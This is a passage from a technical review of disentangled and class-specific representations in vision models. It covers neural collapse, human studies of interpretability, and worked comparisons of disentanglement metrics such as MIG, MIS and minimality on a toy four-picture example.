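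The conflict comes from the training problem rather than the layer, since both results concern the input to the final linear classifier. In the model of Reizinger and colleagues, classes overlap. A picture may be 70% likely to be a cat and 30% likely to be a dog, so the log-odds are 0.85, and the features have to encode that number exactly. In the experiments of Papyan and colleagues, each training picture has one fixed label, and the network is large enough to memorise all of them. The loss keeps falling as the probability of the given label approaches 1, whatever the picture looks like, so differences within a class stop mattering. The first result therefore describes the best possible fit to an unlimited supply of pictures, while the second describes what happens when a network fits a finite set almost perfectly.

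As expected, collapse is weaker on new pictures. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) measured the variation within classes relative to the variation between them. This ratio often approached zero on training pictures, but it did not approach zero on test pictures in any of their settings. In a small network for digits, the earlier layers also collapsed less than the last layer and did so later in training, though the researchers call this evidence preliminary.

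They also calculated how complete collapse on new pictures would limit accuracy. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects, and each group contains five of ten equally common classes. If the network maps every picture to one of two points, no classifier using those features can sort more than 20% of the pictures into the correct one of the ten classes. They then ran experiments in which they trained networks on two broad groups and retrained them on the original classes. The more a network had collapsed before retraining, the lower its final accuracy was.

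The variation left after an apparent collapse can be informative, even on training pictures. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs and trained a network on the five labels until it converged. Clustering the features without further labels then recovered the original ten classes. The variation within each pair was small compared with the distance between pairs, but it still separated the two classes. A decoder that can rescale its inputs may therefore find factors that collapse seems to have erased.

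It is doubtful that neural collapse makes single filters easier to interpret, although Papyan and colleagues list better interpretability among its benefits. The geometry they describe fixes the angles between class means but not the orientation of the whole arrangement, so the means need not line up with individual units. Class-specific filters need a mechanism that ties classes to particular units, such as the gate matrix. The ideal geometry also puts every pair of classes at the same distance, so a boot is as far from a sneaker as it is from a shirt.

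### On-off variables that classes can share

Generative models have long used class labels to separate class from everything else, which researchers often call content or style. In 2000, Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman used bilinear models to separate the two, for example a letter's identity from its font. In 2014, Kingma and colleagues gave the decoder of a VAE the class label as a separate input, so the latent variables only had to represent what the label left out, such as handwriting style. These models treat style as something all classes share. That suits the slant of a digit, but the models have no natural place for features that only some classes have, such as the heel of a shoe.

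Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, let each class use its own selection of latent variables. They started from variational sparse coding, a 2019 variant of the VAE in which each latent variable can be on or off. Its prior is

$$p(z) = \prod_i \big[\alpha\,\mathcal{N}(z_i; 0, 1) + (1 - \alpha)\,\delta(z_i)\big]$$

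With probability $\alpha$ a variable is on and takes a Gaussian value, and otherwise it is exactly zero. For each picture, the encoder outputs the usual mean and variance and also a probability $\gamma_i$ that variable $i$ is on. The divergence penalty becomes

$$\sum_i \Big[\tfrac{\gamma_i}{2}\big(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\big) + \gamma_i \ln\tfrac{\gamma_i}{\alpha} + (1 - \gamma_i)\ln\tfrac{1 - \gamma_i}{1 - \alpha}\Big]$$

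The first term is the ordinary VAE penalty, weighted by the probability $\gamma_i$ that the variable is on. The other two terms keep $\gamma_i$ close to $\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ leaves most variables off. But two pictures of boots may still switch on different variables.

The new term discourages this. For pictures $j$ and $k$ of the same class, it compares their on-probabilities using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. With $m_i$ as the average of $\gamma_{i,j}$ and $\gamma_{i,k}$,

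$$\mathrm{JSD}(j,k) = \sum_i \Big[\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\gamma_{i,j}\,\|\,m_i) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\gamma_{i,k}\,\|\,m_i)\Big]$$

where each probability stands for the on-off distribution it defines. A variable that is certainly on for one boot and certainly off for another costs 0.69 nats, and one that is equally likely to be on for both costs nothing. The full loss averages this over the $N_c$ pairs in each class $c$ and then over the $|C|$ classes:

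$$L = L_{\text{sparse}} + \frac{\lambda}{|C|}\sum_{c}\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{j \neq k \,\in\, c}\mathrm{JSD}(j,k)$$

Here $L_{\text{sparse}}$ is the loss of variational sparse coding, which consists of the reconstruction error and the divergence penalty above. The average on-probabilities for each class form a table much like the gate matrix, but the penalty applies only to whether a variable is on. The variable's value can still differ from one boot to the next, so it can represent something other than class.

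In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grayscale clothing images, the classes for boots, sandals and sneakers shared a variable that changed the heel in latent traversals. The upper-body garments shared another variable, which changed their length. On handwritten digits, two of the variables active for every class controlled stroke thickness and slant. Among the variables active for only some digits, one moved the point where the strokes of a 4 or a 9 cross, and another changed the size of the lower loop in 3, 5 and 8.

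The match within classes is weak evidence because the loss rewards it directly. The sharing between classes is more interesting because the penalty never compares images from different classes, such as a boot and a sneaker. Even so, on-probabilities were more highly correlated between classes of the same type than between classes of different types. The encoder probably switches on the same variables for pictures that look alike, and sparsity encourages this reuse.

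Without labels, plain variational sparse coding also found variables for slant and vertical squashing that were active for every digit, and one for the lower loop of 3 and 5. It did not find a thickness variable common to all digits, and on clothing its two always-active variables had no clear meaning. Sangari Abiz and colleagues say that disentangling methods fail to capture class-specific factors, although Discond-VAE had separated these from shared factors five years earlier. Their evidence is heatmaps, correlations between classes, and traversals that they interpreted by eye. They report no standard disentanglement scores, so it isn't clear how much changing the heel variable also changes the rest of the shoe.

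There is also no proof that the method finds the true factors, since it uses the labels in a penalty and keeps the same prior for every class. The iVAE's theory does suggest why the method might help. A variable that is on for shoes and off for shirts varies among shoes but not among shirts, and a difference in variance between classes made it possible to detect the rotated code for the dot.

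## Whether people understand these representations better

Some researchers have tested whether other people understand a representation by giving them tasks that should be easier if they do. Disentanglement scores don't show this, and neither do traversals that only the researchers themselves have judged.

### Matching a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) had people adjust a generative model's latent variables to make one picture match another. The model generated both pictures from randomly chosen codes. The target picture stayed fixed, and people changed the other using a slider for each continuous variable and a row of buttons for each discrete one.

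If one slider only moves a shape and another only turns it, someone who has worked this out can set each slider once. With an entangled code, each adjustment may undo an earlier one.

The pictures counted as matching when they agreed on 90% of their active pixels, or 75% for handwritten digits. People could skip a target after 30 seconds, or 45 for digits. Ross and colleagues recorded the share of targets each person matched, the time taken, the distance the sliders moved, the error over time and how difficult people found the task.

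Besides dSprites and MNIST, they used a dataset of curves that they called Sinelines. Each curve has 64 points and is a straight line plus a wave:

$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5)$$

The five factors are the line's slope and height and the wave's amplitude, frequency and phase.

On dSprites and Sinelines, people worked with a plain autoencoder, a VAE and a model whose latent variables were the true factors. Of the 90 crowd workers in this part, 30 did the slider task, 15 for each dataset, and each of them tried all three models. Another 105 worked with MNIST, 15 for each model. One MNIST model, a semi-supervised beta-TCVAE, used digit labels to put the digit into its own discrete variable. The table gives average results for all the models except two larger ones for MNIST.

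| Data | Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | VAE | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 83% | 4.0 |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| MNIST | VAE | 40% | 5.9 |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| MNIST | Beta-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
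| MNIST | Semi-supervised beta-TCVAE | 73% | 3.4 |

On the artificial data, the more disentangled models were clearly easier to control, but disentanglement scores didn't fully predict how well people did. The two VAEs had the same DCI score, 0.40, yet people found the dSprites one much harder, even though the true factors were about equally easy to use on both datasets. Thirteen students also did the tasks while thinking aloud, and one noticed that two sliders of the dSprites VAE moved the shape diagonally.

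The results on MNIST are weaker. The VAE was no better than the plain autoencoder. With 15 people per model, the advantage of beta-TCVAE is too small to remain significant after correcting for the study's 435 statistical tests. The semi-supervised model did best, and the students said this was largely because they could choose the digit directly. This is some of the best evidence from human studies for keeping class in one variable and style in others, although the model needed labels to separate them.

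With ten latent variables, people matched 35% of targets with the autoencoder and 71% with the semi-supervised model. The real gap is probably wider, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no digits. That left 42% of the people who tried the larger autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the semi-supervised model.

People can also succeed by trial and error. Students who couldn't make sense of the sliders moved them one by one and watched the match percentage. Trial and error works better if a model can draw only a narrow range of pictures, which might have favoured beta-TCVAE over the autoencoder. A narrower range doesn't explain the semi-supervised model's lead over beta-TCVAE, because the semi-supervised model reconstructed digits more accurately and so could presumably draw a wider range.

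For comparison, the other 60 crowd workers did a simpler task. They saw a picture and some examples, and guessed whether one latent variable was low, medium or high. In one version with Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. The students explained that they matched pictures by eye. Some true factors also made the task unfair, since a wave looks the same at the lowest and highest phase.

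### Predicting what excites a unit

A classifier has no decoder to control, so researchers test its units with examples. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and asked them which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

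The study covered 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people. About 76,000 of the responses passed the quality checks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images.

People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks, and most of the differences between networks were not significant. Neither larger networks nor more data improved people's accuracy. People did slightly worse on the newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. For every network, synthetic images optimised to activate a unit helped people less than real images did.

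The 80% accuracy also depends on an easy test, in which people choose between images at opposite extremes of a unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two networks with new images from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned what a unit responds to most strongly, but this did little to help them predict its response to other images.

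### Right answers for the wrong reason

Scores on even the easy version overstate what people understand. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could still use the weakly activating examples to rule out one of the answers.

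In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. But the transformer is about 26 points above its new baseline, while ResNet-50 is about 23 points above its own. I wouldn't read much into the reversal, since several of these percentages have margins of error of about two points, but it is a reason to doubt small differences between networks in the original ranking.

The same group had already found a related problem in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024). A unit for fish scales responds most to fish and least to, say, dogs, so a person can choose the fish without noticing the scales. To make this shortcut harder, the group chose weakly activating examples from the same or related categories as the strongly activating ones. They report that this only partly solved the problem.

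A study that recruited 481 people mainly examined whether single units are the right thing to show people. For each unit, the study took the 300 images that activated it most and used matrix factorisation to find ten directions in the layer's activations. It then tested the direction that was most often the strongest. With the category control, people were right 76.2% of the time for single units of ResNet-50 and 85.1% of the time for directions. For VGG-16, the figures were 77.1% and 81.5%. The advantage of directions grew in deeper layers.

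This is only modest evidence against reading a classifier one filter at a time, since people also did fairly well with single units. Each direction came from images selected using a single unit, so the result may not hold for directions found in a whole layer at once. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* similarly reports that principal components were more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet. But the directions have to be well chosen, since random ones were less interpretable than single units in Network Dissection.

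### Features from sparse autoencoders

In a 2026 study, Colin and colleagues dropped the two-way choice and tested features that sparse autoencoders had found in six vision transformers. People saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps of where it responds, and a synthetic image. In one task, they clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. In the other, they described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

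In the pointing scores below, 50 is chance and 100 is a perfect click. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of a feature were.

| Network | Trained on | Pointing score | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | class labels | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | class labels | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
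| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The four networks trained without class labels all did worse than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest pointing score and agreement. This is a good reason not to rely on researchers' own impressions.

Colin and colleagues blame the broad pretraining of the four newer networks. Class labels may also have helped the older two, by encouraging features that follow categories people already know. In line with this, features were easier to understand in networks whose broad similarity judgments resembled people's. But six networks are too few to separate these explanations. The study also didn't test single neurons, so it doesn't show whether sparse autoencoders made the networks easier to understand.

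Automatic scores cannot yet replace such studies. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used one model to caption patches of images and a language model to infer from the captions what a feature detects. The language model then used this description to predict the feature's activation on other patches, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and dataset, the score was not strongly related to the usual measures, including one designed to detect whether a feature has a single meaning. It did correlate with how well people predicted activations in a survey (0.62), but the survey covered only 16 people and two features.

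### Units that stand for one class

No human study of class-specific filters appears to exist, by Liang and colleagues or anyone else.

The closest evidence comes from output units, which each represent one class by design. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) generated 100 images for each of 3,299 units in AlexNet, choosing images that strongly activate the unit. They asked people whether the images for a unit had an object in common and, if so, what it was. At least 80% of people saw a common object for 59.3% of the output units, compared with 4.3% of filters in the last convolutional layer and 3.1% of units in the next layer. When people agreed on an object for an output unit, it matched the unit's class 95.4% of the time.

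People can often name a unit that stands for one class, but the name they give is the class label, which the designers already knew.

A name can also mislead people about a hidden unit. One AlexNet unit had a class selectivity index above 0.9, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed monarch butterflies. But 72 of the dataset's 1,241 correctly classified monarchs didn't activate it at all. Bocini (2025), in *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, studied ten neurons of a CLIP network. All ten were almost perfectly selective, so selectivity couldn't explain why people recognised some of their concepts more easily than others.

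*InfoDisent (2024)* tested a different kind of disentangled classifier, which explains its decisions by pointing to typical parts of objects. In a study with 60 participants per dataset, those who saw explanations for the two most likely classes understood the network's decision better than chance. This is weak evidence that the explanations helped, because participants also saw the image and may have recognised the object themselves.

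### Does a "cat" filter repeat the prediction?

Suppose class-specific training works perfectly, and a filter is on exactly when the network predicts "cat". Someone who knows the prediction then learns nothing more from whether the filter is on. In terms of information, let $a$ be the filter's on-off state, $x$ the picture and $\hat y$ the predicted class. Since the picture determines $a$, what the filter adds to the prediction is

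$$I(a;x \mid \hat y) = H(a \mid \hat y),$$

which is zero here. The filter doesn't indicate whether the ears, the fur or the sofa under the animal made the network predict "cat". A filter for pointed ears would at least give a reason, even if it also responded to foxes. The better a filter scores for class-specificity, the stronger this objection becomes.

The reply is that a filter's whole activation map shows where the evidence lies. In the world of four pictures, the map also gives the cat's position, which the prediction leaves out. Liang and colleagues found better localization with the gate, which supports this reply. If the map lit up on the sofa, it would show that the network relies on furniture.

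I think the reply is right but limited, because a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A bright patch on a cat's head could mean ears, whiskers or the texture of fur. The localization test even gives higher scores to maps that cover the whole animal, which show only that the evidence is somewhere on the cat. Grad-CAM also produces class maps for ordinary networks, so class-specific filters can at most make those maps more accurate or faster to compute. Class-specific filters would explain more if the filters for one class responded to different parts, such as the wings and tail of a plane.

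Human studies have had mixed results on whether focused maps help people. Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how concentrated a unit's activation map was and how well people predicted its response. In 2026, Colin and colleagues found a strong rank correlation (0.91) between the concentration of a network's heatmaps and its pointing score. But they compared averages for only six networks, and the pointing score came from the same kind of heatmap. Concentration had a weaker correlation (0.82) with agreement between descriptions, which is scored without heatmaps.

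A fair test of class-specific filters would have to remove the category as a clue. For example, people could see two new pictures of cats and choose the one that activates a cat filter more. Anyone who knew only that the filter responds to cats would have to guess, and would be right about half the time.

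## How class-specific codes score as disentangled representations

Generative models and class-specific classifiers have never really been scored on the same things. When Chen and colleagues tested the mutual information gap (MIG), they treated the three shapes in dSprites and the 50 identities in a set of rendered faces as noise, so their scores leave out everything that resembles a class. The mutual information score (MIS) of Liang and colleagues covers only classes. The world of four equally common pictures is small enough to work out both scores by hand for the same codes.

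### Four codes for four pictures

The separate code has one unit for the animal and one for the position, and the mixed code stores their sum and difference. The other two codes are class-specific. The indicator code has one on-off unit per animal and discards the position. The graded code also has one unit per animal, but the active unit is 1 when the animal is at the left and 2 when it is at the right.

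| Picture | Separate | Indicator | Graded | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat, left | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| cat, right | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, −1) |
| dog, left | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| dog, right | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The scores depend only on how much information each unit carries about each factor and on each unit's entropy. All figures are in bits, and each pair lists the first unit's value, then the second's.

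| Code | About the animal | About the position | Entropy of each unit | Entropy of the whole code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Indicator | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Graded | 1, 1 | ½, ½ | 1½, 1½ | 2 |
| Mixed | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1½, 1½ | 2 |

The cat unit of the graded code is 0 for half of the pictures, 1 for a quarter and 2 for a quarter, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1½ bits. Its value always determines which animal is in the picture, but gives the position only when the animal is a cat. This happens half of the time, so the unit carries half a bit about the position.

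Both factors have an entropy of 1 bit, so MIG is the average of the two gaps between the best unit and the runner-up. For the graded code that is ½(1 − 1) + ½(½ − ½) = 0. Its total correlation is the sum of the units' entropies minus the entropy of the whole code, 1½ + 1½ − 2 = 1 bit. Its MIS is the average of what the units carry about the animal, (1 + 1)/2 = 1 bit. The same sums for the other codes give:

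| Code | MIG | Total correlation | MIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Indicator | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Graded | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 0 | 1 | ½ |

### Why MIG and MIS disagree

MIG ranks the separate code first and the indicator code joint last, while MIS does the opposite. A single unit that stores the animal has an MIG of ½, counting the missing runner-up as 0, and an MIS of 1. Adding a position unit raises MIG to 1 but lowers MIS to ½, because the new unit carries no information about class. Adding a second animal unit instead lowers MIG to 0, because the two units now tie, and leaves MIS at 1. Each addition lowers one score without lowering the other, so training a network to raise one score gives no reason to expect the other to rise.

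MIG is also 0 for three very different codes. The indicator code stores the animal twice but not the position, the graded code keeps all the information but ties the position to the animal, and the mixed code blends the two factors evenly. This is a known weakness of scores based on a gap. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020) built codes that stored every factor either two or four times, and MIG was 0.0 in both cases. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) also reports that MIG falls to 0 when the entanglement is only partial.

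Researchers disagree about whether the mixed code deserves its 0. Chen and colleagues designed the gap to penalise units that are not aligned with the factors. Carbonneau and colleagues think researchers should find the right axes before scoring a code, since rotating it leaves its factors as independent as before. The stricter view seems right for someone who reads a classifier one filter at a time, because that reader has only the axes the network provides.

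### Modular but not compact

Scores that start from the unit instead of the factor tell these codes apart. With $I_{\text{best}}$ as a unit's information about its best factor and $I_{\text{other}}$ as its information about the other one, Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score is

$$1 - \frac{I_{\text{other}}^2}{I_{\text{best}}^2},$$

averaged over the units. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, proposed a pair of scores, minimality and sufficiency. Minimality is the share of a unit's content that concerns its best factor, and sufficiency is the share of a factor that its best unit captures:

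$$\text{minimality} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j \max_i \frac{I(z_j;y_i)}{H(z_j)}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max_j \frac{I(z_j;y_i)}{H(y_i)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of units $z_j$ and $n$ the number of factors $y_i$. (The formulas assume that the picture fixes the value of every unit and factor.)

| Code | Modularity | Minimality | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
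| Indicator | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Graded | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Mixed | 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

The indicator code is perfectly modular, since each of its units depends only on the animal. It isn't compact, because the animal takes up two units, and its sufficiency drops to ½ because the position is missing. Modularity alone doesn't show this loss. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) reports the same fault in the DCI disentanglement score, which stayed perfect when a code lost nine of its ten factors.

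The graded code loses no information, but it stores position separately for each animal. The first unit changes when a cat moves, and the second changes when a dog moves. Someone who learned from pictures of cats which unit controls position would adjust the wrong unit for a dog. MIS can't detect this because it measures only what a unit carries about class.

A code with class indicators can also represent other factors. If the indicator code is given a position unit, so that it has units for "cat", "dog" and "position", its modularity, minimality and sufficiency are all 1. MIG is only ½, because the two animal units still tie, and MIS falls to 0.67. Both headline scores are therefore below their maximum, although most people would presumably call this code disentangled.

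### Why class indicators are never independent

If the cat unit and the dog unit were independent, each being on half of the time, both would be on for a quarter of the pictures. They are never on together. The same holds for any set of classes that exclude one another, so training that rewards independent units works against class indicators. For $C$ equally common classes with one on-off unit each, the total correlation is

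$$(C-1)\,\log_2\frac{C}{C-1}.$$

That is 1 bit for two classes and 1.37 bits for ten, and it approaches 1.44 bits as the number of classes grows.

One solution is to count all the indicators as a single variable, as InfoGAN does with its categorical code. Total correlation measures only dependence between variables, so it becomes 0 for the indicator code. Chen and colleagues also defined MIG for variables made of several numbers, and by that definition the indicator code scores ½, the average of 1 for the animal and 0 for the position. But grouping can hide a real fault as well as remove a false alarm. The graded code, treated as one variable, gets a MIG of 1, although nothing in it separates the animal from the position.

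The exclusion also comes from the labels rather than the filters. Suppose pictures showed a cat, a dog, both or neither equally often. Two on-off units for "cat present" and "dog present" would then be independent, and MIG and MIS would both be 1 with those two properties as the factors.

### The symmetry definition

Higgins and colleagues require every change in the world to have a corresponding operation on the code, and each kind of change to affect only its own subspace. In the indicator code, swapping the animal exchanges (1, 0) and (0, 1), and moving the animal leaves the code unchanged. An operation that changes nothing is allowed, so the code meets both requirements if the whole plane is assigned to the animal and a zero-dimensional subspace to the position. Higgins and colleagues do want a disentangled representation to capture all the factors, but their formal conditions don't require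 it.

The indicator code also satisfies the linear version of the definition, which Tonnaer and colleagues set out as four conditions. The swap acts on the code as a matrix that exchanges its two numbers, and the move acts as the identity matrix. The separate code fails this version unless its values are −1 and 1, because no matrix can turn 0 into 1.

The graded code fails on any choice of axes:

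1. Moving a cat from left to right changes the code by (1, 0), so the position's subspace must contain that direction.
2. Moving a dog changes the code by (0, 1), so the subspace must contain that direction as well. It is now the whole plane.
3. Swapping the animal at the left changes the code by (−1, 1), which should lie in a subspace of its own. None is left.

The linear version fails even sooner. A matrix that turns (1, 0) into (2, 0) also turns (2, 0) into (4, 0), but moving the cat a second time should return the code to (1, 0).

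Yet a simple decoder can recover both factors from the graded code. The position is the sum of the units minus 1, and the sign of their difference gives the animal. So even if a linear decoder can recover the position from a classifier's features, as in the experiments of Reizinger and colleagues, that is no evidence that the position has a unit, or even a direction, that the class does not affect.

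### Which factors count

So far the factors have been "animal" and "position". If the factors are instead "is a cat" and "is a dog", the units of the indicator code match them one to one, and the objection about compactness no longer applies.

With only two animals, MIG stays at 0 because each unit also determines the other factor. With ten equally common classes, MIG is 0.97. Each factor "is class $c$" has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and its own unit carries all of it, while any other unit carries only 0.016 bits. If we instead treat "class" as one factor with ten values, the same network has a MIG of 0, because all ten units tie at 0.47 of the factor's 3.32 bits.

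Joshi and colleagues illustrate the general problem with an electrical circuit. One can measure temperature, resistance, current and voltage separately, but two physical laws link them, so only two can vary freely. A code for all four and a code for just temperature and current are both correct, at different levels of description. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the right level depends on the task and can't be determined from the representation. Similarly, "is a cat" and "is a dog" are two names for one degree of freedom in the small world.

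Almudévar and Ortega make a related distinction between factors, which matter to the task, and nuisances, which don't. If the task is only to name the animal, its position is a nuisance. The indicator code then scores 1 on both minimality and sufficiency, while the separate code's minimality drops to ½ because its position unit now encodes only a nuisance. This ranking matches the one MIS gives. Much of the conflict between MIG and MIS therefore depends on whether anything besides class counts as a factor, although MIG would still require a single unit per factor even if only class counted.

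Real layers have far more units than the small world, which can raise scores by chance. Another common score, the mean correlation coefficient, pairs each factor with a matching unit and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues calculated that for a code unrelated to the data, this score grows roughly as $\sqrt{2 \ln m / n}$ with $m$ units and $n$ samples. With 2,048 filters, as in a layer of the gate's PASCAL VOC network, and 100 labelled pictures, chance alone would give about 0.39.

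### The cases side by side

| Case | Supervision | What it separates | Units it constrains | Main measure | Known cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-VAE | none | factors from each other | all latent variables | 2017 score | blurrier pictures; often misses shape |
| InfoGAN | none, but someone chooses the number of categories | class from style | the code, not the noise | errors in sorting digits | unstable training; results vary between runs |
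| Beta-TCVAE | none | factors from each other | all latent variables | MIG | poor runs remain common; works against correlated factors |
| VAE with few labels | factor labels for 100 or 1,000 pictures | labelled factors from each other | one latent variable per labelled factor | MIG, DCI and others | helps less when some factors lack labels |
| Network Dissection | labelled regions, after training | nothing; it names existing filters | none | overlap with labelled regions | misses concepts that have no label |
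| Part filters | class labels | one part of one class from the rest | filters in the top layers | consistency of the part | less accurate at telling one class from everything else |
| Class-Specific Gate | class labels | classes from each other | filters in the last convolutional layer | MIS | 1.9 points of accuracy on ImageNet |
| PICNN | class labels | classes from each other | filters in one late layer | MIS and masking tests | 6.4 points with 200 classes |
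| FA-CNN | class labels | classes from each other | all final maps, in fixed groups | accuracy and pixel removal | 0.3 to 1.8 points below a standard ResNet-18 |
| Selectivity reward | class labels | classes from each other | units in convolutional layers | class selectivity index | accuracy falls even at the weakest setting |
| iVAE | class or another extra variable | factors whose distributions differ between classes | all latent variables | correlation with true factors | needs many suitably different classes |
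| Ordinary classifier | class labels | nothing by design | none | linear decoding of factors | no unit need represent a factor |
| Class-aligned sparse VAE | class labels | features of some classes from shared ones | whether each latent variable is on | traversals and correlations | no standard scores |
| Semi-supervised beta-TCVAE | digit labels | digit from style | a discrete variable for the digit, continuous ones for style | people matching pictures | needs labels for the digit |

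Generative methods that use class labels reserve part of the representation for what the classes share. The gate, PICNN and FA-CNN instead divide a whole layer among the classes, so at best their codes fall between the indicator code and the graded code. It is not yet known which of the two they are closer to, but training them on dSprites or 3DShapes, where all the factors have labels, would be enough to find out.

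### Choosing a code for a purpose

The separate code, with a decoder, is the most useful for editing pictures because a single control moves any animal. With the graded code, an editor has to know which animal is in the picture before moving it, and replacing a cat at the right with a dog means transferring the value 2 from the cat unit to the dog unit. The indicator code doesn't control position, and switching on "dog" without switching off "cat" gives (1, 1), a code that never occurred in the decoder's training.

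Minimality is the better guide for editing. Almudévar and Ortega trained 36 encoders on each of three datasets and compared several scores with a test of whether changing one factor affects only its own unit. Minimality consistently tracked the test results, even when the factors were correlated, while most of the other scores tracked them weakly or not at all. Sufficiency is better suited to reading a factor from a single unit, since it best predicted how accurately a classifier could do this after training on 1,000 examples. Compactness matters less for editing. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that a light source has a position, direction, colour and size, so a group of units describes it better than one unit.

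Class-specific filters are useful for auditing a classifier's decision because they give the auditor a short list of units to switch off. A high MIS doesn't guarantee that the list is right, as the Gumbel-Softmax variant of PICNN showed, so the masking test is the better check. If the auditor suspects that the network relies on something other than the object, such as where an animal stands, a layer of pure class indicators doesn't help. The auditor then needs a unit, or at least a direction, for the suspected factor, to change it while keeping the animal the same.

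Finding unknown factors is the hardest case, because all these scores need labels, and an incomplete list of factors can mislead. Carbonneau and colleagues took a perfect code for eight factors and scored it on only some of them. Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score fell although the code hadn't changed, since the units for the missing factors looked like noise. (They recommend DCI with random forests, which gives little weight to such units.)

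A sensible first step is to train a generative model without class-specific constraints, using several seeds, and inspect it by traversal. If class labels are available and the classes differ in more than their averages, the iVAE has stronger theoretical support. The class-aligned sparse VAE is worth trying for features that only some classes have, like the heel of a shoe. Class-specific filters are a poor choice because the indicator code discards position, which later analysis of the units cannot recover.
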